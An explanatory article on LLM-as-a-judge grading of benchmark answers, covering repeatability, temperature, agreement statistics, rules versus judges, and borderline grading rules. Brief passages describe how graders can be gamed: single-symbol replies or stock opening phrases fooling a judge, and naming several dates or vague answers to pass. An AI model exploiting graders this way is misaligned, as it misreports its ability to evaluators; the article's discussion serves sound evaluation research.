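# Using a language model to judge whether answers are correct: repeatability, borderline cases and manual checks

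## How a language model grades an answer

In AI testing, a judge is a language model that researchers prompt to decide whether an answer is correct. Researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge and use it mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to score a model. If the questions are multiple choice, a few lines of ordinary code can usually mark the answers. If the model answers in its own words, each answer has to be compared with the benchmark's reference answer to decide whether the two agree. People do this well but slowly, and a single test can produce thousands of answers, so researchers often use a second language model instead.

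A language model judge labels each answer correct or incorrect, and sometimes has a third label, such as "not attempted", for responses that decline to answer. Researchers also use language models to pick the better of two answers. This is a different task, called preference judging, and there may be no right answer to compare with.

### One question, four answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question asks for the day, month and year in which the RIAA, the American record industry's trade body, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. The reference answer, which is the one listed as correct in the benchmark, is "October 23, 2018". Suppose four models return the candidate answers below.

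| Candidate answer | Exact match | "Contains" | SimpleQA's grading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2018 | accept | accept | correct |
| The RIAA certified it Gold on 23 October 2018. | reject | reject | correct |
| October 2018 | reject | reject | unclear |
| October 24, 2018 | reject | reject | incorrect |

Exact match accepts a candidate only if it matches the reference character for character. The looser "contains" rule accepts any candidate that includes the reference text. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested both rules, ignoring capitals, alongside a set of language-model judges. Both rules reject the second candidate, which is correct but puts the day before the month. A programmer can add code to reorder dates, but the next variant will need more code. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of models that answer "the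 FBI" or "F.B.I." when the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

String matching can also accept wrong answers. Another SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The reply "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" contains the reference answer, so the "contains" rule accepts it. Wei and colleagues list this reply as an example of an incorrect answer, because it also names a player who did not score.

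A judge gets the same material as a prompt. The researcher's code pastes the question, the reference and the candidate under about a page of instructions, and the model writes a reply. For the album question, the judge only has to check whether two dates agree, a task researchers call answer matching, so it needs no knowledge of country music. A competent model can do this easily with "23 October 2018".

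"October 2018" is harder to grade, mostly because of the instructions rather than the model's competence. It fits SimpleQA's definition of "not attempted", which covers answers that do not fully give the reference and do not contradict it. But the worked examples in the same prompt mark "Malia" as incorrect when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and the reference is "Malia and Sasha", so a judge could justify either label. Thakur and colleagues told their human graders to mark "December" incorrect where the reference is "December 20". The judge in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) can give a partly correct answer half a point. The same answer could therefore be graded "not attempted", "incorrect" or 0.5, depending on the judge's instructions.

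### The judge as a function

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the judge as a function of three things:

$$v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$$

where *q* is the question, *r* the reference answer, *c* the candidate answer and *v* the verdict. The notation makes one point that is easy to miss: "correct" here means "agrees with *r*". If the benchmark's authors had the date wrong, a judge that did its job would accept the wrong date and reject the right one. This happens. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items have something wrong with them.

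The three inputs do not fix the verdict, though. A fuller version is

$$v = \text{parse}\big(M_s(g, q, r, c)\big)$$

where *g* stands for the grading rules, *M* for the exact model version, *s* for the sampling settings, and *parse* for the code that reads a verdict out of whatever text the model wrote. Each of these can change the verdict while the candidate answer stays the same.

The effect of the grading rules is easiest to see with numbers. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333, while the reference answer was 8,282. The grader marked this incorrect under SimpleQA's original instruction, which required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365 to the reference and told the grader to accept any number within it, so the same answer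 was marked correct. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) has strict rules that allow its judge to ignore differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing, but never to accept a synonym or paraphrase. The second candidate in the table would probably fail under rules like these.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared a small judge with a much larger one from the same family and found an average difference of 1.4% in judgment accuracy. The small judge was mostly stricter and tended to reject rewordings that were less obvious. A product name may not be enough to identify the model version. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, "gpt-5.6" is an alias that sends requests to "gpt-5.6-sol". Haas and colleagues name a dated version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which is better practice, but dated versions can also be shut down. OpenAI's API reference lists a shutdown date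 of April 2027 for a version of GPT-5.1 dated November 2025.

The code that extracts the judge's verdict from its reply gets the least attention. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), the prompt tells the judge to put a 0 or a 1 between two answer tags, and code then looks for the tags. When a judge does not follow the required format, the code in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) records "not attempted", so a correct answer can lose credit. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* stores the method that produced each score (pattern matching, the judge or a fallback judge) so that readers can separate the cases afterwards.

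### Tokens, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. In an example from a teaching page called *temperature and sampling*, a programmer has typed "def calculate_", and the model might put 18% on "total", 12% on "sum", 9% on "area", and spread the rest over thousands of others. If the software samples, meaning it draws at random according to these probabilities, the same prompt can produce different text each time.

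Temperature, *T*, is a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model gives token *i* the probability $p_i$, the software draws with

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A judge that must reply with the single letter A for correct or B for incorrect might give A a probability of 60% and B 40%. At temperature 1, it returns B 40% of the time. At 0.5 the chance of B falls to 31%, and at 2 it rises to 45%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely letter approaches 100%. At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding.

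High temperatures can also be useful, because they make a judge's uncertainty easier to see. A judge that puts 99% on A will return B about once in a hundred times at temperature 1, but about once in eleven at temperature 2. Haas and colleagues used this to find weak spots in SimpleQA's grader. They ran the grader ten times on each answer at temperature 2, then manually reviewed the answers whose grades varied most.

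Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a judge is repeatable. The arithmetic behind the probabilities can shift slightly from run to run, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. Cohere's developer documentation page *Temperature* nevertheless states that "a temperature of 0 will always yield the same output". OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model's reasoning effort is anything but "none", which always applies to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol because they do not offer "none". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out.

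These restrictions come with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many judges now do. SimpleQA's original grader returns a single letter, and *SciEGQA* (2025) prompts its judge for one word. *CorpusQA* (2026) prompts its judge for an explanation followed by a YES or NO. A single choice of token settles a one-letter verdict. A few hundred tokens of reasoning before the verdict affect repeatability because each token influences the ones that follow, so a different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different verdict. By the time the model reaches the verdict, it may give that last token a probability close to 1, which is then a poor guide to how doubtful the case was.

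Written explanations give a person something to read. During development, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found that its list of expected answers was missing valid synonyms that several models kept giving.

### Counting the errors

To find out whether a judge is right, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. A false accept is a wrong answer that the judge marks correct, and a false reject is a correct answer that it marks wrong. Here are invented counts for 1,000 answers to a hard benchmark, on which the tested model got only 100 right:

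| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: correct** | 40 | 60 (false rejects) | 100 |
| **Person: incorrect** | 20 (false accepts) | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 40 out of 100 (40%). Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 880 out of 900 (97.8%).

The judge and the person agree on 920 of the 1,000 answers, or 92%, but the judge misses most of the correct answers and reports a score of 6% where the true score is 10%. Agreement is high because most answers are wrong, and two graders who mostly say "incorrect" will agree most of the time, whatever they base their grades on. A judge that rejected all the answers without reading them would still agree with the person on 90% of them.

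Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi share one formula,

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For kappa, $p_e$ comes from each grader's own habits. The person accepts 10% of answers and the judge 6%, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.852, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.46. That is a much less flattering number than 92%.

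Scott's pi pools the two graders first. Together they accept 8% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.8528, and pi also comes to 0.46. The two statistics separate when the graders differ more in strictness: for the judge that rejects everything, kappa is exactly 0 and pi is −0.05. Thakur and colleagues prefer pi for this reason. Kappa treats a difference in strictness as part of the background, and that difference is one of the things a check of a judge should catch. (Anyone copying the formula from their paper should know that the version among its metric definitions carries Scott's name but is Cohen's.)

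Their data show the same distortion with the imbalance reversed. They used 400 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark on which the tested models got most answers right, so a lenient judge would look good. Llama-3 8B, a small judge, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. It marked 76% of one model's answers correct, while Llama-3 70B, which agreed with people far more closely, marked 64% correct. Human graders, measured against their own majority vote, averaged 98.5% agreement and a pi of 0.96.

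Imbalance between correct and incorrect answers also affects how far a single rejection can be trusted. To check SimpleQA's references, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions and ran the grader on the replies. The grader rejected 56, and when they read these, they found that 15 were false rejects. More than a quarter of the rejections were mistakes, yet sensitivity was still about 98%, assuming the grader made no false accepts. They read only the rejected replies, so this check gives no figure for specificity.

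### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a judge is reliable may mean whether it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same answer, whether its verdicts are right, or whether anyone can predict which answers it will accept. A judge can be reliable in some of these senses but not others. Exact match always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and anyone can read its code to see exactly what it will accept, but it always rejects the correctly dated sentence about Carrie Underwood's album. Another judge might agree with people on 98 answers in 100 and still give different verdicts on "October 2018" from one run to the next.

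Evidence that a grader is accurate is easily mistaken for evidence that it is repeatable, and vice versa. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's verdicts by hand and disagreed with two, which showed that it was right on nearly all of that sample but not whether a second run would return the same verdicts. Lowering the temperature can make a grader more consistent without making it more accurate.

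Written grading rules don't always answer the third question, because they can leave part of the decision boundary, the line between what the judge accepts and what it rejects, undefined. For "October 2018", SimpleQA's definition points to one label and its worked example to another, and no written rule determines which one the model gives.

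## Choosing between fixed rules and a judge, with or without a reference answer

A benchmark can use three kinds of grader. A rule-based grader compares answers by fixed rules such as exact match or symbolic equality, and costs almost nothing to run. A judge that sees the reference answer needs a model call for each answer, but it can handle wordings that no programmer anticipated. A judge can also work from the question and the candidate answer alone, which helps when nobody has written reference answers, but it then has to work out for itself whether the answer is right.

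A reference answer simplifies the judge's task. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and colleagues write $\mathcal{A}_Q$ for the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$. Without a reference, a judge has to decide whether the response $R$ belongs to that set, $R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$. With a reference answer $a$, it only has to do answer matching, which means deciding whether $R$ matches $a$, written $R \equiv a$. Answer matching fails when a question has several correct answers that are not rewordings of each other, because a correct response may not match the reference.

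### What the reference answer adds

Chandak and colleagues began with MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers are numbers or short expressions. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer problems from the hardest level. They graded its answers with Math-Verify, a rule-based grader that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal, then treated those grades as ground truth and measured how well other methods agreed with them.

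| Method | What the model sees | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | question, answer, reference | 0.98 |
| Judge: Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | question, answer, reference | 0.97 |
| Judge: DeepSeek V3 | question, answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | question, single option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | question, all options | 0.26 |

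DeepSeek V3 did much worse without the reference answer than a model about 400 times smaller did with it. In the multiple-choice rows, the tested model picks or checks options, and no judge is involved. The low figures in those rows mean that the model's success with options did not reliably show whether it had solved the open question.

MATH is an easy case, though. Code can already grade it, and the table only shows how well each method reproduced the code's verdicts, including its mistakes. The harder test used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice benchmarks whose answers are often phrases. Chandak and colleagues removed the options and kept the correct answer as the reference. People then graded 800 responses from four frontier models by different developers on both benchmarks. No grader could be an expert in every subject, so they compared each response with the reference,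 used web search and calculators, and spent an average of more than a minute per response. They also noted whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. The results cover the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders judged to meet these two conditions.

When given the reference answer, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models did about as well as people. Judges without a reference did clearly worse. For DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, over 80% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. Chandak and colleagues suggest a link to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily. A simpler explanation may be that a frontier model's wrong answers usually look plausible, and a judge without a reference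 has little besides plausibility to judge them by.

This comparison favours judges that see the reference, because the people saw it too. If a reference was wrong, a judge that copied the mistake would have agreed with them. But *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that judges were generally less accurate without a reference. It collected 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect response each, labelled by at least two people, so guessing scores 50%. Removing the reference cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%. Ten of the other eleven models lost between 5.6 and 19 points. The exception, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, scored below 50% with or without the reference.

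Adding a reference-based judge costs little. Chandak and colleagues found that evaluating 17 models on open questions with a judge cost no more in total than using multiple choice, because models write longer replies when given options. Switching the judge between DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B hardly changed the models' ranking.

Dropping questions that were vague or had several answers removed more than half of the material and tilted the rest towards science and mathematics, so the near-human agreement applies to questions with a single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could game the judge, for instance by giving vague or multiple answers in the hope that one would pass. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that some judges are easy to fool. Replies consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised Llama-3-70B's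 average false-accept rate to 80.6%, though the rate for OpenAI's o1 stayed at 6.0%.

Comparing an answer with a reference can also be harder than checking it directly. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle (a path that leads back to its start), a short program can look for the cycle. Comparing the answer with a reference graph is more work, and a correct graph may look nothing like the reference.

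### Correct answers that fixed rules reject

Rule-based graders usually fail by rejecting correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem in a large mathematics collection four times, then graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based grader common in model training. They showed about 226,000 of the rejected answers to two language models, along with the reference answers. Both models judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on only one. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract gives it as a share of all responses. The count omits correct answers that only one model recognised.

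They sorted the causes into 31 types. Here are some of their examples:

| Reference answer | Rejected answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| $(-\infty, -5)$ | $k < -5$ | interval or inequality |
| $18.8^\circ$ | 18.8 | missing unit |
| $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ | form of the expression |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 | named variables |
| Any odd number of participants | odd | wording |
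| $600/7$ | 85.71 | exact or rounded |

The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers, followed by formatting and notation. A programmer could fix several of these rows with a little more code. But in the last row, 85.71 is correct only if the question allows a rounded answer, so some of the 38.5% may depend on a generous reading of what counts as correct.

How well rules work depends heavily on the type of answer. On the balanced set from Yan and colleagues, Math-Verify was right on 85.6% of numbers and 75.6% of expressions, but only 51.6% of free-text answers, about the same as guessing. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, judging with the reference, scored 98.0%, 94.8% and 91.4% on the same three types. Math-Verify also scored only 55.0% on multiple choice, but it is a tool for comparing mathematics, so that result is weak evidence of how well code written to find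 an option letter would do.

Software benchmarks have a similar problem, even though their rules look much more thorough. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from a Python project and runs tests on its fix. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI settled on a set of 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests fails any fix that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

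A strong model kept failing these problems, so 59.4% is too high an error rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound. That is still above the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Having a model write the rules does not yet solve this. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 222 agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job step by step with tools. They asked 19 models to write a program for each task that would pass valid attempts and fail invalid ones, then ran the programs on 4,993 attempts with known verdicts. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid attempts but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6%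 of the invalid attempts and accepting 67.4% of the valid ones.

Most of the false rejects came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program included a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless look-up tool the task allowed, so it rejected all nine valid attempts. None of the model's own tests used that tool, and the model finished without ever getting the program to accept a complete solution. In other cases the tests passed only because the model's sample solutions were based on the same mistaken assumptions as its program.

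Fixed rules can also be too lenient. When screening tasks, Yin and colleagues excluded 35 from the Terminal-Bench benchmark because the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. They excluded another task because its grader gave opposite verdicts on the same attempt in repeated runs. Exact match always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but a grader that runs other programs can change its verdict if those programs behave differently between runs.

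### Where judges go wrong with the reference in view

A judge with a reference can still be too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with people on legal questions that had official answers. They agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Nearly all the disagreements were false rejects (10.8% of all answers) rather than false accepts (0.9%). The judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct, about ten points below the 72.0% that people did. It tended to reject answers that were true but less specific than the official one.

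*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found the opposite tendency in mathematics. Strict symbolic rules and an 8-billion-parameter judge disagreed on 59 of 400 responses, and in every case the judge accepted what the rules rejected. Some of the 59 were probably correct answers in a form the rules could not parse, but the judge also gave credit for unfinished work. The audit found no false accepts by the rules in the 400 responses, though their true error rate may still be above zero. The usual approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper 95% limit at 3/400, or 0.75%.

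*Checking the Checkers* concludes that model-based graders mostly lean towards accepting answers, and cites one with 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects on a set of mathematics problems. It also reports a grading model with the opposite tendency, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A new judge may therefore err in either direction, so its errors need to be measured.

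The same review reports that nine frontier judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes, because they make many of the same mistakes. Some of these mistakes come from the reference. If it omits a correct answer, every judge that relies on it is likely to mark that answer down, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error the judges share. Lee and colleagues found that judges sometimes follow their own knowledge instead of the reference, but that causes other errors.

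Hard cases lower the accuracy of judges considerably. Yan and colleagues put together 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. On these, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 96% to 88%, and GPT-4o's from 93% to 73%. Math-Verify scored 76%, and on numerical answers it beat every model they tested. These results are weak evidence for fixed rules, because Yan and colleagues chose cases that confuse models, whether or not they would confuse code, and because 709 of the 1,000 responses were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 71%. The judges often made simple mistakes, such as rejecting a correct list because its values came in a different order, or rejecting an expression because it was not simplified.

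### Rules first, then a judge

Good rules rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one, so many researchers run the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a judge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) does this for search questions. An answer that exactly matches one on the reference list counts as correct, and a judge checks the rest. *SciIF* (2026) uses code to check numbers, units and limiting cases, and instead turns to a judge when the code cannot apply a rule or read the output.

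The effect of a second opinion on accuracy is easy to work out. Let $s_r$ and $t_r$ be the sensitivity and specificity of the rules, and $s_j$ and $t_j$ those of the judge on the answers that the rules rejected. For the two together,

$$\text{sensitivity} = s_r + (1 - s_r)\,s_j, \qquad \text{specificity} = t_r\,t_j$$

A judge that rechecks only the answers the rules reject can correct false rejects, but it can also add false accepts and can't remove any. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 hard questions right, and the rules accept 70 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The measured score is 7%, while the true score is 10%. If the judge classifies 95% of the correct answers and 95% of the wrong answers it receives correctly, it recovers 28 or 29 of the 30 missed answers but also accepts 45 of the 900 wrong ones. The measured score rises to about 14%, which is further from the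 true score than 7% was. A judge used this way on a hard benchmark needs very high specificity because most of the answers it receives are wrong.

*StudyBench* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on the judge. Its rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, or 11%. The judge then accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 rejected answers, which raised the score to 37%. If the judge's verdicts are all correct, as the benchmark's calculation assumes, the rules accepted only 30% of the correct answers. But if the judge wrongly accepted 5% of the wrong answers it checked, around 200 of the 1,753 would be mistakes. StudyBench uses only the rules for training models and reserves the judge for its leaderboard.

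Xu and colleagues did use a judge in training. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to check only the answers that the rules had rejected. This added about 6% overhead to training, and the resulting models scored up to 10 points higher on a set of questions whose answers are hard to grade.

Careful rules can grade most answers without a judge. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses rules for 229 of its 231 web-browsing goals and a judge, GPT-5.1, for the other two, which call for a subjective comparison. The rules ignore accents, capitalization and stray punctuation. They treat "thirteen" as 13 and match whole words, so "10" does not match part of "100". If a rule is badly written, the code reports an error instead of giving the model a zero.

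To test the rules, Ishmam and Marino also ran the judge on a set of recorded attempts, and the two agreed 99.87% of the time. But the judge marked about 98.6% of the attempts as successes, so a rule that accepted every attempt would have agreed with it almost as often. The figures are consistent with one disagreement in 768 attempts, 11 of which the judge marked as failures. Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.95, so agreement remains high after correcting for chance. However, there were so few wrong answers that the test provides little evidence of how the rules handle them.

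The way they built the rules is better evidence on that point. For each goal, they collected three correct answers in different styles and three near misses. A second AI agent then looked for answers that the rules would get wrong, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. Before a rule went into use, it had to accept the reference answer and all the correct examples, and reject the near misses and the reference answers to other goals. The process also exposed five wrong reference answers. In a separate check of 200 attempts, people agreed with the judge on 98.5%, so it was reasonable to compare the rules with the judge.

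Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, similarly advises companies that audit AI systems to use code for everything it can check and to keep judges for questions of meaning. The study's four judges, which had no reference answers, nearly always repeated their verdicts, even when the word counts they gave as reasons changed from run to run. Code can count the words instead. This advice assumes that the code is correct, but the programs in VerifierBench made mistakes, and testing them on several different valid solutions would have exposed many of these.

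### Which grader for which answer

Long reports and written proofs often have no short reference answer to match, so researchers give the judge a rubric, a list of requirements to check one by one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that judges mainly err by accepting a requirement on partial evidence or by adding conditions that the rubric does not contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average, so a second judge may be more useful here than the review's figure of two votes from nine judges suggests.

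Missing steps cause a similar problem in proofs. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), researchers read 17 proofs on which their automatic checker and GPT-5.4 had disagreed. GPT-5.4 was right on 13, and in 10 of those the checker had accepted a proof that left out an important step.

The table below lists the options. The advice on numbers, expressions and short phrases has the best support, mainly from Yan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. The rows on questions with several correct answers and on missing references follow from the known limits of matching, and none of the studies above compared the alternatives directly.

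| Type of answer | Start with | Then | Test especially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | code that finds and compares the letter | judge with reference, if the code finds no letter | long replies that mention several options |
| Number | numerical comparison with a stated tolerance and unit | judge with reference, for rejected answers | rounding, missing units |
| Formula, equation or interval | symbolic equality | judge with reference, for rejected answers | unsimplified forms, unfinished work |
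| Name, date or short phrase | match against all listed forms, ignoring case and punctuation | judge with reference, for rejected answers | less specific answers, extra wrong names |
| List | code that compares the items | judge with reference, for rejected answers | whether order matters |
| Several different correct answers | code that checks the required property, if possible | judge with every known correct answer | correct answers missing from the list |
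| Software or agent task | tests that run the result | a person reads a sample of the failures | valid solutions that work differently, skipped tests |
| Long report | judge with a rubric | second judge, and a person for disagreements | partial evidence, added requirements |
| Written proof | strong judge that checks every step | expert review of a sample | missing steps |
| Any answer without a reference | people write references, at least for a sample | judge without reference, only where this is impractical | plausible wrong answers |

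## Writing grading rules for borderline answers

A judge that rejects a correct list because its values are in a different order has made a mistake, which a stronger judge would probably avoid. Whether to accept "October 2018" when the reference answer is "October 23, 2018" depends instead on what the benchmark's designers want to count as correct.

Published grading rules vary a lot on such borderline answers. Three sets of rules come from projects that trained judges to compare an answer with a reference. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 4-billion-parameter judge that can run Python code and convert units. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers science answers. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes four alternative prompts and a list of rulings from human annotators. A fourth set is the guidelines that Thakur and colleagues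 gave the people who graded trivia answers in their study.

| Borderline answer | CoSineVerifier | SCI-Verifier | CompassVerifier | Human guidelines for trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing unit | correct | no rule | no rule | no rule |
| Rounded number | correct if equal at two decimal places | "rounding tolerance", no figure | "rounded appropriately" in two prompts, 1% in one, no rule in one | no rule |
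| Part of a list | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect, as underspecified |
| Less specific than the reference | must "align" with the reference | incorrect, as a deviation | incorrect, as a deviation | incorrect |
| Wrong claim in the explanation | ignore it | ignore it | ignore it | incorrect |
| Right answer, then withdrawn | incorrect | third label | incorrect | no rule |
| Refusal | no rule | third label | third label | no rule |
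| Cut off before the end | incorrect | third label | third label | no rule |

### Units and rounding

The CoSineVerifier prompt lists "16 vs 16km" as a match. That is reasonable if the question asks how many kilometres away the next town is, but if it only asks how far, 16 could mean miles. Comparing "16 miles" with "16km" is harder, because the prompt includes instructions both to disregard units and to convert values where necessary, so it could support either verdict.

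The instructions given to the tested model also affect grading. Zheng and colleagues told models to leave the unit out of the final answer box. Their grading prompt has no rule on units, so a judge comparing "7.16" with the reference "7.16 mm" may have no indication that "mm" was left out as instructed.

For rounding, the two rules with actual numbers work quite differently. Let *r* be the reference and *c* the candidate. Feng and colleagues accept *c* if it equals *r* after rounding to two decimal places. One of the prompts from Liu and colleagues allows a 1% tolerance:

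$$|c - r| \le 0.01\,|r|$$

Comparing answers to two decimal places is too loose for small numbers and too strict for large ones. If the reference is 3/2500 (0.0012), a judge following the rule literally would accept 0.0031, because both round to 0.00. It would reject 1,234.57 when the reference is 1,234.56. The 1% rule gets both of these right, but it accepts 1998 when the reference is 2018. Liu and colleagues also describe their tolerance as being for "floating-point variations", the tiny differences that computer arithmetic produces. Because 1% is much larger than these differences, a judge could apply the tolerance to every number or to hardly any.

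If a grading rule uses only a phrase like "rounded appropriately" or "rounding tolerance", the judge has to decide how far an answer can be from the reference. Haas and colleagues avoided this problem in SimpleQA Verified by writing an acceptable range next to the reference answer.

### Missing detail, extra claims and hedges

Thakur and colleagues measured how often two of their best judges caught different kinds of wrong answer. When an answer named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo marked it incorrect 98.3% of the time and Llama-3 70B 96.6%. When an answer was underspecified, they did so only 33.9% and 23.3% of the time. One such answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers that identify Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I.

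The judges may have accepted underspecified answers mostly because of a gap in their instructions, rather than a weakness in the judges themselves. The human graders had a written rule that underspecified answers are incorrect. Thakur and colleagues say they based the judge prompts on the same guidelines, but the template they print for the main evaluation doesn't include this rule. A judge that accepted "Edward" may have applied a looser standard for a match.

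Adding the rule does not always help. Thakur and colleagues also compared prompts of about 45 to 300 tokens, and the longest included the "December" example. With detailed instructions, the three strongest judges agreed with people slightly more often, while the others agreed less often.

Zheng and colleagues used a stricter test for their human labels, in which two answers are equivalent if each can be transformed into the other. They had language models write alternative forms of reference answers, and their prompt for chemical yields lists "high yield" as an equivalent of 85%. That pair fails the two-way test because nobody can recover 85% from "high yield". "December" fails as an equivalent of "December 20" for the same reason. A person can apply the test without knowing much about the subject.

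The rule sets differ more on extra claims. Under all three judge prompts, the judge must compare only the final answer and ignore errors in the reasoning. The human guidelines allow extra information only if it is not wrong. A response that gives the right date for a meeting but wrongly states in its explanation that the guest came from Rome would pass under the judge prompts and fail under the human guidelines. Ignoring such errors makes sense for mathematics problems, where the result is usually what counts, but less so for a benchmark meant to measure how often a model states falsehoods.

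A model can also hedge or change its answer within a response. The rulings from Liu and colleagues accept a response if the model corrects an initial wrong answer, and reject it if the model abandons an initial right one. On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, they also accept a correct choice even if the model expresses a lot of doubt. A second prompt that Zheng and colleagues tested counts only the last answer and rejects the response if that answer is unclear. None of these rules clearly covers an answer such as "December 20 or December 21". If a judge accepts such answers, a model can raise its score by naming more dates.

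### Eight answers under two sets of rules

The table below shows the grades that eight invented answers would get under the CoSineVerifier prompt and under the CompassVerifier prompt with the 1% tolerance. Where the CompassVerifier prompt has no rule, the grade follows the annotators' rulings. The sixth question asks for a country that borders both France and Germany.

| Reference | Candidate answer | CoSineVerifier | CompassVerifier |
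|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km | 16,000 m | correct | correct |
| 7.16 mm | 7.2 mm | incorrect | correct |
| All five Tudor monarchs | Four of the five | incorrect | incorrect |
| December 20 | December | incorrect | incorrect |
| December 20 | He had come from Rome. Final answer: December 20 | correct | correct |
| Belgium; Luxembourg; Switzerland | Belgium | incorrect | correct |
| December 20 | I can't answer this without internet access. | incorrect | invalid |
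| 45 m/s | The speed is 45 m/s. As a check, substituting this | incorrect | invalid |
| **Score** | | **2 of 8 (25%)** | **4 of 8 (50%), or 4 of 6 (67%)** |

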